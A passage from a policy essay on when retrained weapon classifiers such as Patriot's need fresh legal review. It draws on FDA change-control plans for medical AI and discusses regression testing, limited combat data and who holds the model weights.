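A better threshold for a new legal review would be a change in any fact the earlier legal conclusion relied on. Suppose lawyers approved a classifier on the understanding that it labels at most one airliner in ten million as a missile. Engineers retrain it to correct its error on a fighter jet, and the new rate is three in ten million. The weapon has the same purpose and the same code, but the lawyers now have to reconsider. Nobody knows whether such a fact has changed until engineers have tested the new version. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is still at most one in ten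 million would take 30 million independent airliner tracks without an error. A poor test could therefore leave the lawyers unaware that they had anything to review.

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If a weapon's makers retrained its network without checking for regressions, the new version would be open to that objection even if the original was not.

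Legal review is also poorly suited to preventing friendly fire, the failure that prompts a correction like Patriot's. The rules on choosing targets mainly protect civilians and people who are out of the fight. A weapon that often destroys its own side's military jets might still pass a review of whether it can distinguish civilian aircraft from military ones, so protection against friendly fire has to come mostly from the testing rules.

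### A plan for changes agreed in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same question about retrained models, because makers of diagnostic software want to improve their products as they collect more scans. Requiring a new application for every version would be slow, but allowing unlimited retraining would undermine the original approval. In December 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a legal basis for approving a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without filing a new application for each.

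In its guidance, the FDA asks makers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. It also includes the results a new version must achieve. A change outside this plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

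An invented example shows what such a plan might contain for a medical product and for a weapon:

| Part of the plan | Software that finds bleeding in brain scans | Classifier of radar tracks |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | The weights, after training on scans from two more makes of scanner | The weights, after training on newly identified aircraft tracks |
| What must stay the same | The purpose, the patients and the type of scan | The labels, the inputs and the region of use |
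| Test | 2,000 scans that nobody used in training | 3,000 unused tracks resembling the failure; old and new versions compared on three million recorded tracks; a fixed set of missile tracks |
| Acceptable result | Finds at least 95 percent of bleeds and no fewer than the old version | No errors on the 3,000 tracks, no new case of an aircraft labeled a missile, and no type of missile recognised less often |
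| If the new version fails | Doctors keep the old version | Crews keep the old version under tighter firing rules |

Setting the acceptable result in advance would work well for weapons too. After a shootdown, officials want the weapon back in service, and a target chosen then can easily become whatever the new version achieves. A tester could cite an agreed plan when resisting the kind of pressure Hawley saw over PDB-6. The plan could also limit the number of attempts at the same test.

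Such a plan would also fit the existing directive. The officials who approve a weapon could include the plan in their approval, and retraining within the plan would not need another senior review.

But the FDA's scheme relies on a steady supply of cases whose true answers people later learn, which air defence usually lacks. Suppose 100 hospitals each use the software on 50 scans a day, and one scan in 20 shows a bleed. Over 30 days, the scans will include 7,500 bleeds. If an update raises the software's miss rate from 5 to 10 percent, it will miss about 750 of them instead of 375. Doctors will not discover every miss, and errors with some diseases take years to come to light, but an increase of that size would be hard to overlook.

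Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 war, too few for anyone to detect such an increase, so the regression could remain in the weapon for years. A plan for a weapon therefore has to require much more evidence before release.

An enemy, unlike a disease, may also study the software and change its missiles to avoid detection. If it does so between the approval of a plan and the next update, the missile tracks in the agreed test would be out of date. The plan would need an expiry date, or a requirement to replace its test cases whenever intelligence officers learn of a new missile.

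A plan also cannot cover a failure that nobody imagined. The makers of a track classifier could have foreseen the need for more examples of landing aircraft, which might have been enough to correct the error in the Tornado case. If the F/A-18 was lost to a false track, the correction might have needed a new label or data from another sensor. Either change would rightly fall outside the plan in the table, because it would alter what the weapon does with every track. Plans of this kind are best suited to routine updates, and the correction after a serious accident will often need a full review.

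### Who is able to make the correction

All these rules assume that someone can change the model. An armed force that can only send measurements to a supplier's model and receive labels back can restrict fire, raise a confidence threshold or add a guard, but it cannot retrain the network or repair its weights. If it holds the weights, its engineers can attempt both, but without the original training data they can't use replay, so they may cause more regressions than the supplier would.

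The presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly installing a retrained classifier in a weapon. The memorandum doesn't define a material change, so officials would again have to decide whether new weights count as one. The clause also lets the government block a supplier's corrections but doesn't give it the means to make its own.

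*Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) links the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

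A supplier's ability to change a model may be a security risk, but it also allows quick corrections. An armed force that removes this ability needs another way to correct the model quickly. The contract could require the supplier to hand over the weights, training recordings and training program for every version it delivers. Government engineers could then practise correcting a deliberately planted fault while the supplier was still available to help.
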